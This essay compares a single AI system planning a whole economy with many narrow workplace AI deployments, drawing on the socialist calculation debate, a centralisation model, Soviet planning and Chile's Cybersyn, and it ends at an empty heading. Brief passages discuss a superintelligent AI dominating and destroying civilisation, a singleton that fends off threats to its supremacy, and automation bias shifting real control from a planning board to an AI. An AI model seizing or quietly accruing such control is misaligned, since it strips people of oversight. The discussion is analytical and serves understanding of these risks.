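# A single AI running society compared with the automation of many jobs

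## The two pictures and how to tell them apart

People who worry about what artificial intelligence (AI) could do to society tend to have one of two outcomes in mind. In one, a single AI system runs a country's economy and politics in pursuit of one overall aim. In the other, thousands of companies and public offices each use AI to take over particular jobs, and the harm comes from the combined effect of their choices, without a single system or aim behind them. The causes differ, and the remedies probably do too, but public debate often mixes the two outcomes. When AI executives argued in November 2026 over handing decisions to AI, Castro (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the industry finds it increasingly hard to separate the question of whether machines should govern people from the question of whether they should do more of people's work.

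Imagine a government that has told one AI system to raise an index of national welfare, made up of income, health, schooling and public order. Every night the system takes in data from banks, hospitals, warehouses and tax offices, and by morning it sends out production targets, prices, hospital budgets and drafts of the laws its plan requires. A town of 30,000 people loses its dairy because the plan assigns the milk to a plant 200 kilometres away. When the mayor objects, the ministry replies, truthfully, that the index will rise, and nobody there could draw up another plan anyway.

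In the other picture, the same town has no plan. The dairy's owner uses AI for orders and invoices and does not replace two clerks who retire. An insurer on the high street settles claims with AI and closes its training scheme. The council uses AI to answer letters about benefits. Each decision saves money, and most of the people who made them could defend them. Ten years later, the town has few openings for a twenty-year-old, the council collects less tax, and the mayor has nobody to complain to because no one chose the result.

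Researchers have described both scenes. In *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Naudé (2022) describes an extreme version of the first, in which one superintelligent AI dominates the planet and destroys civilisation on purpose or by accident. In *Harms of AI* (2021), the economist Daron Acemoglu gave an early list of harms from many separate uses of AI: excessive automation, lower wages, more inequality, weaker competition and damage to political debate. He conceded that there was no conclusive evidence at the time that these harms were imminent or large.

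### The terms

An *objective function* is the measure that a system tries to make as high as possible. Economists have the same idea under the name of a utility function, and Naudé counts the reward functions and loss functions of AI research among its equivalents (developers push a loss function down instead of up, which comes to the same thing). An *optimiser* is a system that searches for the actions that score highest on such a measure. If U(a) is the score that follows from action a, and the result is uncertain, the optimiser picks

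a* = argmax E[U(a)]

that is, the action with the highest expected score, averaging over the possible results according to their probability. Costs to other people do not enter by themselves. Naudé writes them as a separate term, C(a), so that the thing to maximise becomes E[U(a) − C(a)], and somebody has to put that term in. If the insurer's measure is claims settled per hour, the closed training scheme weighs nothing in it.

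Today's AI is not necessarily an optimiser, even though nearly all of it is a product of optimisation. Developers adjust a system until it does well on some measure, but the finished system may not search for anything. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, describe language models before reinforcement learning (training by reward) as "dynamical systems, but not optimizers", and say developers have to train them to act as optimisers. The researchers put the same questions to several models, mostly at least 30 times each, and split the errors into bias, where a model keeps making the same mistake, and variance, where its answers scatter. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. One would not expect scattered mistakes from a machine steadily pursuing a wrong goal. These findings are a reason to use the word "optimiser"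 carefully, but they are a weaker basis for forecasting, because the frontier models tested date from 2025 and, in one model family, the larger versions were more consistent on easy questions.

A *single optimiser*, then, is one AI system whose objective covers a whole society and whose plans direct its economy and politics. None exists.

A single optimiser is easy to confuse with a *singleton*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines that agency as one that can fend off any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. The agency may be a machine, but a world dictatorship would also qualify, and so would a democratic world republic full of people pursuing their own goals. An AI that planned one country while neighbouring states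 stayed independent would be a single optimiser but not a singleton. Naudé uses the word only for a dominant superintelligent AI, but Bostrom's wider sense is more useful because it leaves open whether people or machines are in charge.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions from computer science and identified four properties that come in degrees: autonomy, efficacy (how much the system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. A *narrow deployment* is an AI system with one bounded job, whatever else it can do, and the town without a plan has many of them.

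### Three questions and four hard cases

The single optimiser and the many narrow deployments differ in three respects at once:

- How many systems are there?
- How broad is each one's objective, meaning how much of life does its measure count?
- Who has the final say, meaning which person, body or machine can refuse a decision and make the refusal stick?

Even if each of the three questions had only two answers, there would be eight combinations, and the two scenes cover two of them. Much confusion comes from treating evidence on one question as if it settled the others.

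Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, similarly separates the autonomy, generality and intelligence of AI systems, and thinks the main danger lies in combining high levels of all three. These are properties of a system, however, while the three questions concern its place in a society. A system that can do almost anything may still have a narrow objective. It can also act for hours without direction while a supervisor keeps the power to halt it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, include that power in what they mean by control.

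Four cases that fit neither scene neatly show how the questions come apart.

| Case | How many systems | What the objective covers | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's loan model | One per bank | Repayment of loans | The bank, within the law |
| A national power-grid dispatcher | One per country | The cost of supplying electricity | The grid operator and its regulator |
| A planning board that follows an AI's advice | One | The whole economy | The board on paper, possibly the AI in practice |
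| Ten thousand copies of one model in ten thousand firms | Ten thousand jobs, one model | Each firm's own task | Each firm over its copy, the supplier over the model |

The loan model takes an applicant's income, debts and payment record and estimates the probability of default. It scores one application at a time and doesn't search for anything. Suppose the bank refuses everyone above 4%. People at the bank chose that cut-off and could move it to 5% tomorrow. An applicant refused at 4.1% may feel governed by a machine, but can try another bank. That option depends on there being more than one scoring system. If every bank bought its scores from one vendor, the applicant would meet the same refusal everywhere, even though no system had gained a broader objective or more authority.

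The grid dispatcher does search. In simplified form, it chooses an output gᵢ for each power station i to minimise the total cost Σ cᵢ(gᵢ), while total output matches demand, each station stays within its capacity and no line carries more than it can bear. This makes it an optimiser in the strict sense, and a whole country depends on this single system from minute to minute. Still, few people would say that it governs them. Its objective and constraints cover only the cost and flow of electricity, so it cannot trade a hospital's budget against cheaper power, and engineers can overrule it. It is harder to say at what point it would begin to govern. An official could add factory output to the objective, then household heating, then food prices, and no single addition would obviously turn the dispatcher into a planner.

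The planning board case depends on who makes the final decision. There is one system, and its objective is as broad as it can be, but the law gives the decision to people. Bengio and colleagues call such an arrangement a human in the loop, meaning that people keep authority by reviewing and approving actions before anyone carries them out. They also describe how automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny, can undermine this arrangement.

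Suppose the board accepts all 400 of the recommendations it receives in a year. That alone proves little, since all 400 may have been good. But if the members could not have recognised a bad plan and had no workable alternative when they voted, the final say has passed to the AI, even though no law changed and the system seized nothing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) grades AI agents by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A board can go from approver to observer on this scale without any change to its formal powers.

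Whether the ten thousand copies count as many systems or as one depends on what goes wrong. If one firm writes bad instructions for its copy, the damage mostly stays in that firm. If the model itself has a flaw, all the firms have it at once. This is a *correlated failure*, in which many systems fail together because they share a cause. Companies already buy AI in a similar way. Of the 30 widely used agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, almost all ran on three families of models, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The researchers note that price changes, outages or safety lapses at one supplier could disrupt many products. Nine of the 30 agents explicitly let customers choose among providers, which reduces this dependence somewhat.

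The copies share a model, but they are not a single optimiser, because they have no common objective and nobody draws up a plan for them. Researchers disagree about whether they could come to act together anyway. The engineer K. Eric Drexler has argued that advanced AI can remain a collection of separate services, while Bostrom thinks the world will more likely than not end up with a singleton of some kind.

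### Narrow jobs, general systems

In the phrase "narrow deployment", "narrow" describes the job the AI is given, not the range of tasks it can do. The AI now taking over office work is mostly general-purpose, able to do many kinds of task. Narrow AI also exists, and Bengio and colleagues define it as AI designed for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. The loan model is narrow AI in this sense.

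Staufer and colleagues found that 11 of their 30 agents were advertised for automating ordinary business functions such as personnel, sales, customer support and IT. All 30 were general-purpose products, so the finding shows that companies sell general systems for bounded jobs. It doesn't show what share of all workplace AI is general-purpose, because the study excluded specialised products such as agents built solely for legal analysis. Specialised products are often built on a general model too. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a customer service chatbot designed by one company and powered by another company's general-purpose system.

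HubSpot, which makes business software, is an example of how agents are limited to particular jobs. Its customers build agents called Breeze by filling in templates, and the agents run on OpenAI's models. According to Staufer and colleagues, an agent's limits come from the tools it has permission to use and the roles of its users, and it works mainly inside the company's own databases. Because these limits are largely settings, an office manager may need only a new instruction, access to another database and perhaps an afternoon to give a claims agent a different task, whereas developers must retrain a chess program to change its task.

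This weakens Naudé's 2022 argument that AI posed little threat of escaping human aims so long as it stayed in "small worlds", simple settings with known options and probabilities. The argument was reasonable for narrow AI, but it applies poorly to a general-purpose system in a small job, because the employer chose the job's limits and can change them. Aguirre makes a related point about predictability. A chess program may surprise its opponent with a move but will only play chess, whereas it is hard to predict even the range of things a general-purpose AI might do. Still, a model's objective can be narrower than its abilities. If a model that could draft a national budget is used to match invoices, its objective is, for now, about invoices.

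### Three measures

A single optimiser and many narrow deployments can be compared on three measures. *Severity* is how many people a harm would affect, how badly and for how long, if it happened. It excludes likelihood, which needs a separate argument because a severe harm can be unlikely. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of probability and severity. *Concentration of control* is the degree to which a few people, firms or systems make the important decisions. *Governability* is how well people can notice, stop and reverse a harm, and hold someone responsible for it.

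Concentrated control does not always make a system hard to govern. The grid dispatcher concentrates control about as far as possible, but when it fails, the power goes out, everyone notices at once, and an engineer on duty has the authority to step in. In the town where the dairy, the insurer and the council each automated a little, control is spread across hundreds of offices, and it is hard to say in which year someone should have stepped in, or who it would have been.

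## Whether one AI could know enough to plan an economy

An AI that closes a town's dairy and sends the milk 200 kilometres away has to know, or assume, a lot about lorries, fuel, spare capacity and what the townspeople will put up with. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether any central body could know enough to direct a whole economy. This is called the socialist calculation debate because the planners of the time were socialists, but most of the arguments apply to any single planner, human or machine. AI has reopened the debate because data and computing power, which the old planners lacked, are now cheap.

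### Mises on prices for coal and iron

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate with a claim about prices. Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, was willing to assume that planners knew what people wanted. Consumers under socialism could still swap cigars for cigarettes, and officials could watch the going rate. The difficulty lay with production goods, meaning the mines, machines and raw materials that go into making other things. Premise by premise, the argument runs like this:

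1. The community owns all production goods.
2. Goods that have only one owner never change hands in a sale.
3. Where nobody buys or sells a good, it has no money price.
4. Without money prices, planners have no common unit in which to add up coal, iron, machines and hours of work.
5. Without a common unit, they cannot tell which way of making something costs least, so they cannot plan rationally.

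Mises's example is a new railway. It would make some transport cheaper, and in a market economy its builders would compare that saving with the cost of laying and running the line. Planners would have a list of the physical resources the railway would save and a list of those it would use, with no way to subtract one from the other. They could still order the railway built, but they would be guessing whether it was worth building.

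Mises expected the reply that state firms could trade with one another. If a coal syndicate supplies an iron syndicate, he wrote, no price can form unless each syndicate owns its means of production, and then the system is no longer socialism. He asserted this more than he argued for it, and later socialists attacked it. He allowed one exception, for an economy where nothing ever changed. Planners there could in principle keep using the last market prices, but he thought no real economy could be like that.

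### The part a computer can do

Some of a planner's work is plain arithmetic. Take an economy that makes only coal and iron, and describe it with an input-output table, which records how much of each good goes into making the others:

A = [[0.2, 0.3], [0.4, 0.1]]

The top row is about coal. Each tonne of coal uses up 0.2 tonnes of coal in the mining, and each tonne of iron uses up 0.3. The bottom row is about iron, which goes into both coal (0.4 tonnes for each tonne, so it is an odd sort of mine) and iron itself (0.1). Households want 60 tonnes of coal and 30 of iron. If x₁ is the total output of coal and x₂ of iron, then

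x₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 60

x₂ = 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 30

The solution is 105 tonnes of coal and 80 of iron. The mines use 21 tonnes of the coal and the ironworks use 24, which leaves the 60 that households want. With thousands of industries, the planner solves the same problem with a bigger table, A. The solution is x = (I − A)⁻¹d, where x lists the total outputs, d lists the final demands, and I is the identity matrix. A computer can calculate x in rounds. In this example, it starts with the final demands of 60 and 30, adds the 21 tonnes of coal and 27 of iron needed to make them, then the 12.3 and 11.1 needed to make those, and continues until the additions are too small to matter.

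The same table also provides a common unit, which Mises thought planners would lack. Suppose each tonne of coal and each tonne of iron takes one hour of direct labour. Counting the labour inside the inputs as well, a tonne of coal takes 2.17 hours and a tonne of iron 1.83. Martinelli's *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* describes a scheme that Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, two present-day advocates of planning, based on such labour values. Workers in the scheme buy goods with certificates for hours worked.

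Mises objected to valuing goods by the labour they take. Suppose two products each take ten hours of labour in total, but one uses two units of a scarce raw material and the other uses one. Measured by labour, they have the same value, although the first uses more of the scarce material. The objection is correct, but a planner can meet it by using *shadow prices*. A good's shadow price is the amount by which the plan's score would rise if the planner had one more unit of that good, so a scarce material has a high shadow price however much labour went into it. Mises came close to granting this in 1920, when he wrote that planners might value a machine by asking what people would lose without it, but could not turn the result into a money price.

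The premise about the common unit looks wrong for an economy on paper. A computer can work out a consistent plan and a set of prices to go with it, but only if somebody supplies the numbers for the table, the final demands, the stock of resources and the objective.

### Lange's planning board

In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange described a planner that would need far fewer numbers. Households would choose their jobs and their purchases as they do in a market. A central planning board would announce prices, and managers of state-owned firms would have to produce up to the point where the cost of one more unit equals the price, a rule that Friedman sets out in *Ronald Coase, Abba Lerner, and the Calculation Controversy*. The board would then raise the price if buyers wanted more than the firms offered and lower it if they wanted less.

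Suppose that at a price of p, buyers want 120 − 10p tonnes of iron and the ironworks, following their rule, offer 20p tonnes. The board knows neither formula. It announces a price of 3, and buyers ask for 90 tonnes while the works offer 60. It then tries 5, and buyers ask for 70 tonnes while the works offer 100. At 4, both figures are 80, so the board keeps that price.

This is a clever answer to Mises. The coal and iron syndicates do not have to own anything for a useful price to appear, as long as their managers obey the rule and the board reacts to shortages. The board also does not need a description of every furnace. Lange did assume that the trials would converge, as he admitted in *The Computer and the Market* (1967), a short essay that also declared the trials out of date. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins had said that nobody could solve so many equations in practice. Lange now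 replied "so what's the trouble?" and said a computer would solve them in less than a second.

He thought the market was itself an old and rather slow computing device that might never reach an answer. In the iron example, suppose the works base each year's output on the previous year's price. After a price of 3, they make 60 tonnes, and buyers bid the price up to 6. The next year they make 120 tonnes, which buyers will take only if it is free. A computer can simulate these swings without putting anyone out of business.

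Lange's board did not need to know the two formulas, because real buyers and real ironworks took part in every trial. A computer that runs the trials internally needs the formulas before it starts, so Lange lost this advantage when he replaced the board with a computer. He was more cautious about computers than his most famous line suggests. He wrote that some economic processes might be too complex for any machine, that consumer goods should stay on the market, and that actual sales would have to confirm the computer's forecasts.

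### Who would have told the planner

In the coal and iron economy, the ironworks might move to a poorer seam of ore and need 0.4 tonnes of coal for each tonne of iron, while the planner's file still has 0.3. The right output would then be about 118 tonnes of coal and 86 of iron, but the planner would order 105 and 80. The ironworks would burn 32 tonnes of coal instead of 24, leaving households with 52 tonnes instead of the planned 60.

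The planner's prices are also wrong, and a faster computer would not correct them. A tonne of iron takes 2.14 hours of labour to produce, but the planner prices it at the old figure of 1.83, so an engineer who uses that price to compare iron with another material will use too much iron.

A foreman at the furnace probably knew within a day that it needed more coal. In a market, the foreman doesn't have to tell anyone, because the works buy more coal, the price rises a little, and other users burn less. Under a plan, the new figure has to get into the planner's file, and the foreman may have reasons to withhold it, or to overstate it as 0.5 to have some coal to spare. Cockshott and Cottrell saw this difficulty and wrote, in a passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *Problem with Technosocialism*, that planners need the right incentives as well as the right hardware, so that people gain by supplying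 accurate information.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) put knowledge like the foreman's at the centre of the debate. He argued that economic problems arise only because things change, and that to respond well, people need to know about particular circumstances, such as an idle machine, a ship about to sail half empty, or surplus stock that could fill a gap. Nobody has all of this knowledge, which exists in scattered bits that may contradict each other. Official statistics leave it out because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in place and quality. Hayek concluded that decisions should stay with the person on the spot. The economist Don Lavoie later named this argument the *knowledge problem*, according to Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*.

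The person on the spot also needs to know something about the rest of the world, and prices supply that information. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer because a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. Most users never learn which, and don't need to. They see that tin costs more and use less of it, the makers of substitutes get more orders, and tens of thousands of people adjust in roughly the right way without instructions.

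Hayek wrote that if one mind had all the data, finding the best plan would be a matter of pure logic, but that starting there is "to assume the problem away". This criticism applies to some early work on AI planning. Cockshott's *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* starts from a list of goods that the planners require and does not address how they chose them.

Hayek's argument about statistics is probably the weakest part of his case today. A planner in 1945 had to work from tables that left out most of the detail, because clerks could not record and add up anything finer. A modern database can record every wagon of ore separately, with its location and quality, and a sensor on the furnace could correct the 0.3 figure within the hour.

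Later writers put more emphasis on *tacit knowledge*, which people use but cannot easily put into words or data. The 1945 essay doesn't use the term. A foreman who can tell from the sound of a furnace that it is running too hot has this kind of knowledge and couldn't enter it in a file. Martinelli adds that much useful knowledge depends on who holds it. For example, the cheapest way for Sarah to get a working car may be a local mechanic who is her uncle and would give her a discount only because she is the one asking.

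### When knowledge can travel

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig (2025) work out what would follow if AI made most of this knowledge portable. They add two assumptions about information to a standard model of why firms own what they own, and show when centralised ownership produces more in total than local ownership.

The simplest case has a headquarters and two managers, who might run two cafés in a franchise. They first agree on who owns the cafés. Then each puts in effort that no contract could spell out, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the parties could have joined. Ownership determines what each party could still earn if the others left, which affects how much effort is worth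 making.

Two numbers do most of the work. The coordination gain λ, which is at least 1, is the factor by which a party's effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs the cafés together. Local autonomy α, between 0 and 1, is the share of a manager's contribution that the manager could still realise without headquarters. The payoff from all three parties working together is the same whoever owns the cafés, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains of a manager's incentive is λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés, and 1/6 + α/2 if the manager owns one. The incentive under headquarters is the stronger one when

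λ > 1 + 3α

With α at 0.2, coordination would have to make effort more than 1.6 times as productive. Headquarters also has a stronger reason to invest when it owns everything, so centralisation must do better above this threshold.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add local knowledge. They assume that a café is worth nothing to anyone who doesn't know how to run it in that street. If managers cannot pass this knowledge on, a headquarters that owns both cafés but has the cooperation of only one manager can run only one café, so it gets no coordination gain in that case. Headquarters therefore gains nothing by owning the cafés, while the managers lose their fallback and put in less effort. Local ownership is then better however large λ is. This is Hayek's conclusion, and in the model it depends on the single assumption that knowledge cannot be transferred.

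If AI can record the knowledge and copy it, the café and the knowledge can change hands together, and the earlier condition applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think this is already happening. Software learns the habits of expert staff from transcripts of their work, and Walmart's head office may know more than a shopkeeper about local tastes. They note that AI can also make the head office's knowledge easy to copy, in which case a local manager may be able to do without the head office.

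Knowledge that reaches the centre is of little use if nobody there can take it in. So the last step is to let headquarters handle only K of the N local businesses at a time, where the coordination gain appears only for those it handles. Adding up the incentives of all the managers, and assuming that the businesses are alike, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find that centralisation produces more if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

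For ten businesses and α = 0.2, the bracket is about 1.24. If headquarters can handle only five of the ten, the threshold is twice that, about 2.49. If it can handle all ten, the threshold is 1.24, so a coordination gain of 25% would be enough.

| Businesses handled, out of 10 | Threshold for λ if α = 0 | If α = 0.2 | If α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.00 | 6.22 | 8.67 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.49 | 3.47 |
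| 8 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 2.17 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.24 | 1.73 |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Centralisation produces more when λ is above the threshold, but below it the condition doesn't show whether centralisation or local ownership produces more. With five businesses handled and α = 0.2, for example, the threshold is 2.49. If λ is 2, managers have less reason to make an effort than under local ownership and headquarters has somewhat more, so total output depends on whose effort counts for more.

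The condition depends on the share of businesses that the centre can handle. If a national planner could properly process one business in a hundred, λ would have to exceed about 120 (again with α at 0.2) for the condition to guarantee anything. The model also uses the same λ for every combination of businesses, an assumption that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call quite strong. Two cafés that share a supplier may gain a lot from joint direction, but a café and a tin mine probably gain almost nothing.

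The bigger gap between this model and a single optimiser concerns prices. The model takes the value of the firm's output as given, but a real firm measures that value in money, at prices that other buyers and sellers have set. Mises noticed that the state and municipal enterprises of 1920 could keep sensible accounts because a market economy surrounded them. A headquarters that absorbed all its suppliers and customers would lose those prices and would need shadow prices instead, along with all the data that go into them. The model is therefore a good reason to expect larger and more centralised firms, but a much weaker reason to expect that a single firm or ministry could take over everything.

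### What could keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces that work against centralisation, including rare cases. Models that learn from past data do well on common situations and worse on rare ones, where a person on the spot may still know better. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect this advantage to shrink as AI improves, which seems right. Still, if Hayek was right that economic problems arise only from change, rare cases may matter more than their number suggests, because a planner is most needed when conditions are unusual.

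Delay is another obstacle to central planning. Signals take time to travel and links fail, so trading programs run close to the exchange, and a rover on Mars has to act without waiting for Earth. The obstacle is minor for most economic decisions, such as setting the output of an ironworks, because they don't have to be made within a millisecond. But even an economy run entirely by machines would need to make some decisions locally.

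Law may also prevent centralisation where it would be worthwhile. Merger control limits how much one firm can own, privacy rules can keep data in separate places, and licensing rules for doctors and pilots reserve certain decisions for people. Some people will also want a human judge or coach, however capable the machine is. A government that wanted a single planner could repeal most of these barriers, which it could not do with delay or rare cases.

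AI may also make the economy harder to understand. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention that AI systems create more situations that other AI systems have to allow for. If the ironworks, the mines and the stove-makers all use AI to change their methods every week, the planner's table goes out of date faster than it did when foremen made the changes. The planner's capacity has to grow faster than the complexity it has to handle, and nothing in the model ensures that it will.

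The evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, a trend towards centralised decisions. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to schedule when each shop mixed dough, baked and handed out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest US retailers' share of the market grew from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today, and that firms which spend heavily on information technology tend to grow larger. Concentration can have other causes, such as mergers, and a large chain still buys supplies such as flour at prices it doesn't set alone.

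### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Several recent replies argue that planning would fail even if an AI could collect and process every existing fact, because planning also needs some knowledge that does not exist until people compete to find it.

The households in the coal and iron economy want 60 tonnes of coal and 30 of iron. Nobody can look up whether they would want an iron stove that burns half as much coal, and the households themselves may not know. To find out, someone has to build a few stoves, put a price on them and take the loss if they don't sell. If they do sell, the final demand changes, and the whole table may change too. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023) argues more generally that treating the economy as one enormous mathematical problem assumes away change, and growth along with it.

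On this view, prices are guesses as well as data. The Daily Economy's *The Knowledge Socialists (Still) Can’t Calculate* gives the example of a grocer who estimates whether collard greens will sell at a profit and finds out afterwards whether buying them wasted resources. A wrong guess loses the grocer money, which gives the grocer a reason to guess carefully.

The preprint *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* (2026) applies this to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. It argues that these models learn from records of what people did in markets, and that those records do not contain opportunity costs, meaning the value of whatever someone gave up. A bid for another tonne of coal shows what the ironworks would sacrifice to get it, since the bidder could have spent the money on something else, but a log of the coal it burned last year does not.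 If the plan replaced the market, there would also be no new market records. The planner would then be relying on records of an economy that no longer existed, much as Mises imagined planners living for a while on remembered prices.

This is a good argument against a planner that only observes, but it is weaker against one that can also seek information. Such a planner could hold auctions among the users of coal, much as Lange's board would have learned from shortages, and it could send a thousand stoves to one town to see what happens. The preprint's data do not settle the matter, because they concern which of 127 companies built around AI between 2022 and 2024 survived. The finding that dependence on one model supplier helps to predict survival comes from companies in a market, so it is little evidence about an economy without markets.

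Martinelli, a philosopher, made the stronger claim in 2024 that central planning is impossible in principle, whatever AI is used. Martinelli sorts agents by whether they can pursue goals or set new ones. A speed camera is *active*, since it responds to passing cars in a fixed way. A chess program is *reactive*, since it chooses its own route to a goal that somebody gave it. People are *proactive*, since they can come up with new goals, such as leaving the office to stroll by a lake. Markets adapt because entrepreneurs set goals that nobody had set before. Martinelli argues that governments and AI systems are reactive at best, because they get their goals from members, developers or users, and that a plan without independent entrepreneurs therefore cannot replace what those entrepreneurs do.

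The claim about AI is the weak point. Martinelli's examples of new goals are buying gold ahead of inflation, letting a flat in London and launching a remote control for washing machines, all described as means to a profit. AI agents with a broad aim now choose intermediate goals that nobody listed for them, and it is hard to see why the aim of making a profit could lead a person to new goals but never a machine. In 2025 Anthropic let a model make the key decisions for a small online shop. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that it made no profit and that some of its choices were comically bad, but one model's failure doesn't show that no AI could be an entrepreneur, and the model is old by now. Martinelli deals with more general AI in a footnote, saying it is reasonable to assume that artificial general intelligence is impossible because people cannot model the complexity of the human mind. That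 is a strong assumption for a proof to depend on in late 2026.

One version of the argument does not need the premise about machines. Discovery in a market depends on people who disagree and can act on it. A stove-maker who thinks the planner is wrong about stoves needs iron, a workshop and the right to lose money in order to prove it. AI that is good at discovery helps such people at least as much as it helps the planner. A single AI planner could set aside resources for experiments, but it would choose them by its own estimate of what might work, so it would not try ideas it rated as hopeless. It could correct for this by creating thousands of AI entrepreneurs with separate budgets, letting them bid against each other and allowing the successful ones to grow. That might work very well, but the AI would then be running a market instead of planning production.

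People also change their behavior in response to a plan. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* argues that "there is no fixed economy waiting to be measured," because expectations partly create the economy and shift when a planner intervenes. A foreman who knows that his report will affect how much coal he gets tomorrow will write a different report. Customers and competitors also react to what businesses do, but a firm that misjudges the reaction usually loses its own money, while a national planner's mistake would affect everyone at once.

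Readers who replied to the Cosmos Institute essay accepted that AI would not make total planning work, but thought this was too demanding a test. One wrote that there could easily be ten times as much central planning as there is now, because sensors, machine vision and language models let a state monitor far more than it used to, and that it could do a great deal of damage in the process. Another compared an ant colony with a human body, which is much more centralised even though neither has a central planner for every cell. This reader thought AI could make societies more like the body without ever producing a complete plan.

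That objection seems right, and it means the knowledge problem offers only limited reassurance to anyone worried about a single optimiser. Mises and Hayek argued that people would be poorer under a planned economy than under a market, not that a government would be unable to impose one. An AI that misses the stoves, misjudges the coal and never hears about Sarah's uncle could still set prices and close dairies for years, as long as it managed well enough for the people who installed it to keep it.

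## What planned systems and simulations have shown

The Soviet Union ran its economy by central plan from 1928 until shortly before it broke up in 1991, so a planner that knows too little can evidently stay in charge for decades. Under the plan, a mostly rural country became an industrial power that built more tanks than Germany during the Second World War and put the first person into orbit. But shoppers queued for ordinary goods, and by the 1980s growth had nearly stopped.

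### Balancing an economy in tonnes

Gosplan, the state planning committee, worked mostly in physical quantities. For each important product, its staff drew up a *material balance*, a sheet listing sources (output, stocks and imports) on one side and uses (industry, construction, households, exports and reserves) on the other. In the coal and iron economy of the previous section, the sheet for iron would show 80 tonnes of output on one side and, on the other, 42 tonnes for the mines, 8 for the ironworks and 30 for households.

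The work got difficult when a number changed. Suppose the leadership wants households to have 36 tonnes of iron instead of 30. A clerk raises the iron target by 6 tonnes, to 86. Making the extra iron takes another 1.8 tonnes of coal and 0.6 tonnes of iron, so neither sheet balances. Raising the targets to cover those amounts requires still more coal and iron, and the targets settle near 108 tonnes of coal and 88 of iron after several more rounds.

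Gosplan had roughly 2,000 of these sheets and only a few months a year to reconcile them, so it usually stopped after a round or two of corrections. It closed the remaining gaps by telling factories to use less coal per tonne of iron than they needed, or by cutting deliveries to low-priority users, often households. Soviet engineers proposed a national computer network for this work in the 1960s, but the government never built it in full. A modern computer would remove this particular problem, since it could run all the rounds very quickly.

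### Why managers hid what they could do

A faster computer would have done less to correct the misleading figures that factories sent in. Gosplan based each year's target largely on the previous year's output, and managers earned bonuses for meeting their targets. Suppose an ironworks has a target of 80 tonnes but could make 100. A manager who makes 100 gets a good bonus once, then faces a target of 100 or more every year afterwards. It is safer to make 82 and hide the spare capacity. This is called the *ratchet effect*, after a tool that turns in only one direction.

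A little algebra shows how strong the effect can be. Let the bonus be b roubles for each tonne above the target, and let the planner move the target each year by a share θ of the gap between output and target. An extra tonne this year earns the manager b now. It also raises next year's target by θ tonnes, the following year's by θ(1 − θ), and so on, and each of those tonnes costs the manager b. If the manager discounts future income at a yearly rate r, the extra tonne is worth only

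b × r / (r + θ)

With r at 10% and θ at 0.5, the effective incentive is one sixth of b, so a bonus of 6 roubles a tonne has the same effect as a bonus of 1 rouble. If the planner adjusts fully every year (θ = 1), the incentive falls to one eleventh of b.

Better data could make this worse. A planner that tracks a furnace's output in real time can tie targets more closely to past output, which raises θ. Sensors still can't measure how much the furnace could have made if the foreman had tried a different mix of ore. The obvious remedy is to promise to keep targets fixed for several years. Soviet reformers tried versions of this, but the authorities kept revising the targets. A planner with the power to change any target will probably find it hard to convince managers that their targets will stay fixed.

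An AI planner would face the same problem, at least as long as the people or machines reporting to it had something to gain from what they reported.

### Chile's Cybersyn

Chile made an early attempt to use computers for this kind of work. In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government brought in Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, to help it run the many companies it was taking over. The team on the resulting project, Cybersyn, connected factories to the capital by telex, a network of machines for sending typed messages, and wrote software for a single mainframe computer to check the incoming figures. It also worked on an economic simulator and built a prototype operations room with seven swivel chairs and wall displays.

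In Cybersyn, factories sent in a few figures, such as output, stocks of raw materials and absences. Software compared them with the expected range and raised an alert if something looked wrong. Under Beer's design, the alert went first to the people closest to the problem, and to higher officials only if those people had not fixed it in time. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, therefore treats Cybersyn as an example of feedback with people making the decisions, not as proof that anyone could optimise a national economy from the centre.

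Cybersyn's best-known success came in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike and Chile's government used the telex network to direct the trucks that were still running. This showed the value of quick messages more than that of planning software. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before the whole system was in regular use. Chile also had high inflation, strikes and trouble getting foreign credit in those years, so nobody could separate Cybersyn's effect on output from theirs. People who cite it as a planned economy that worked, or as one that failed, are overstating the evidence.

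### Planning inside a shop chain

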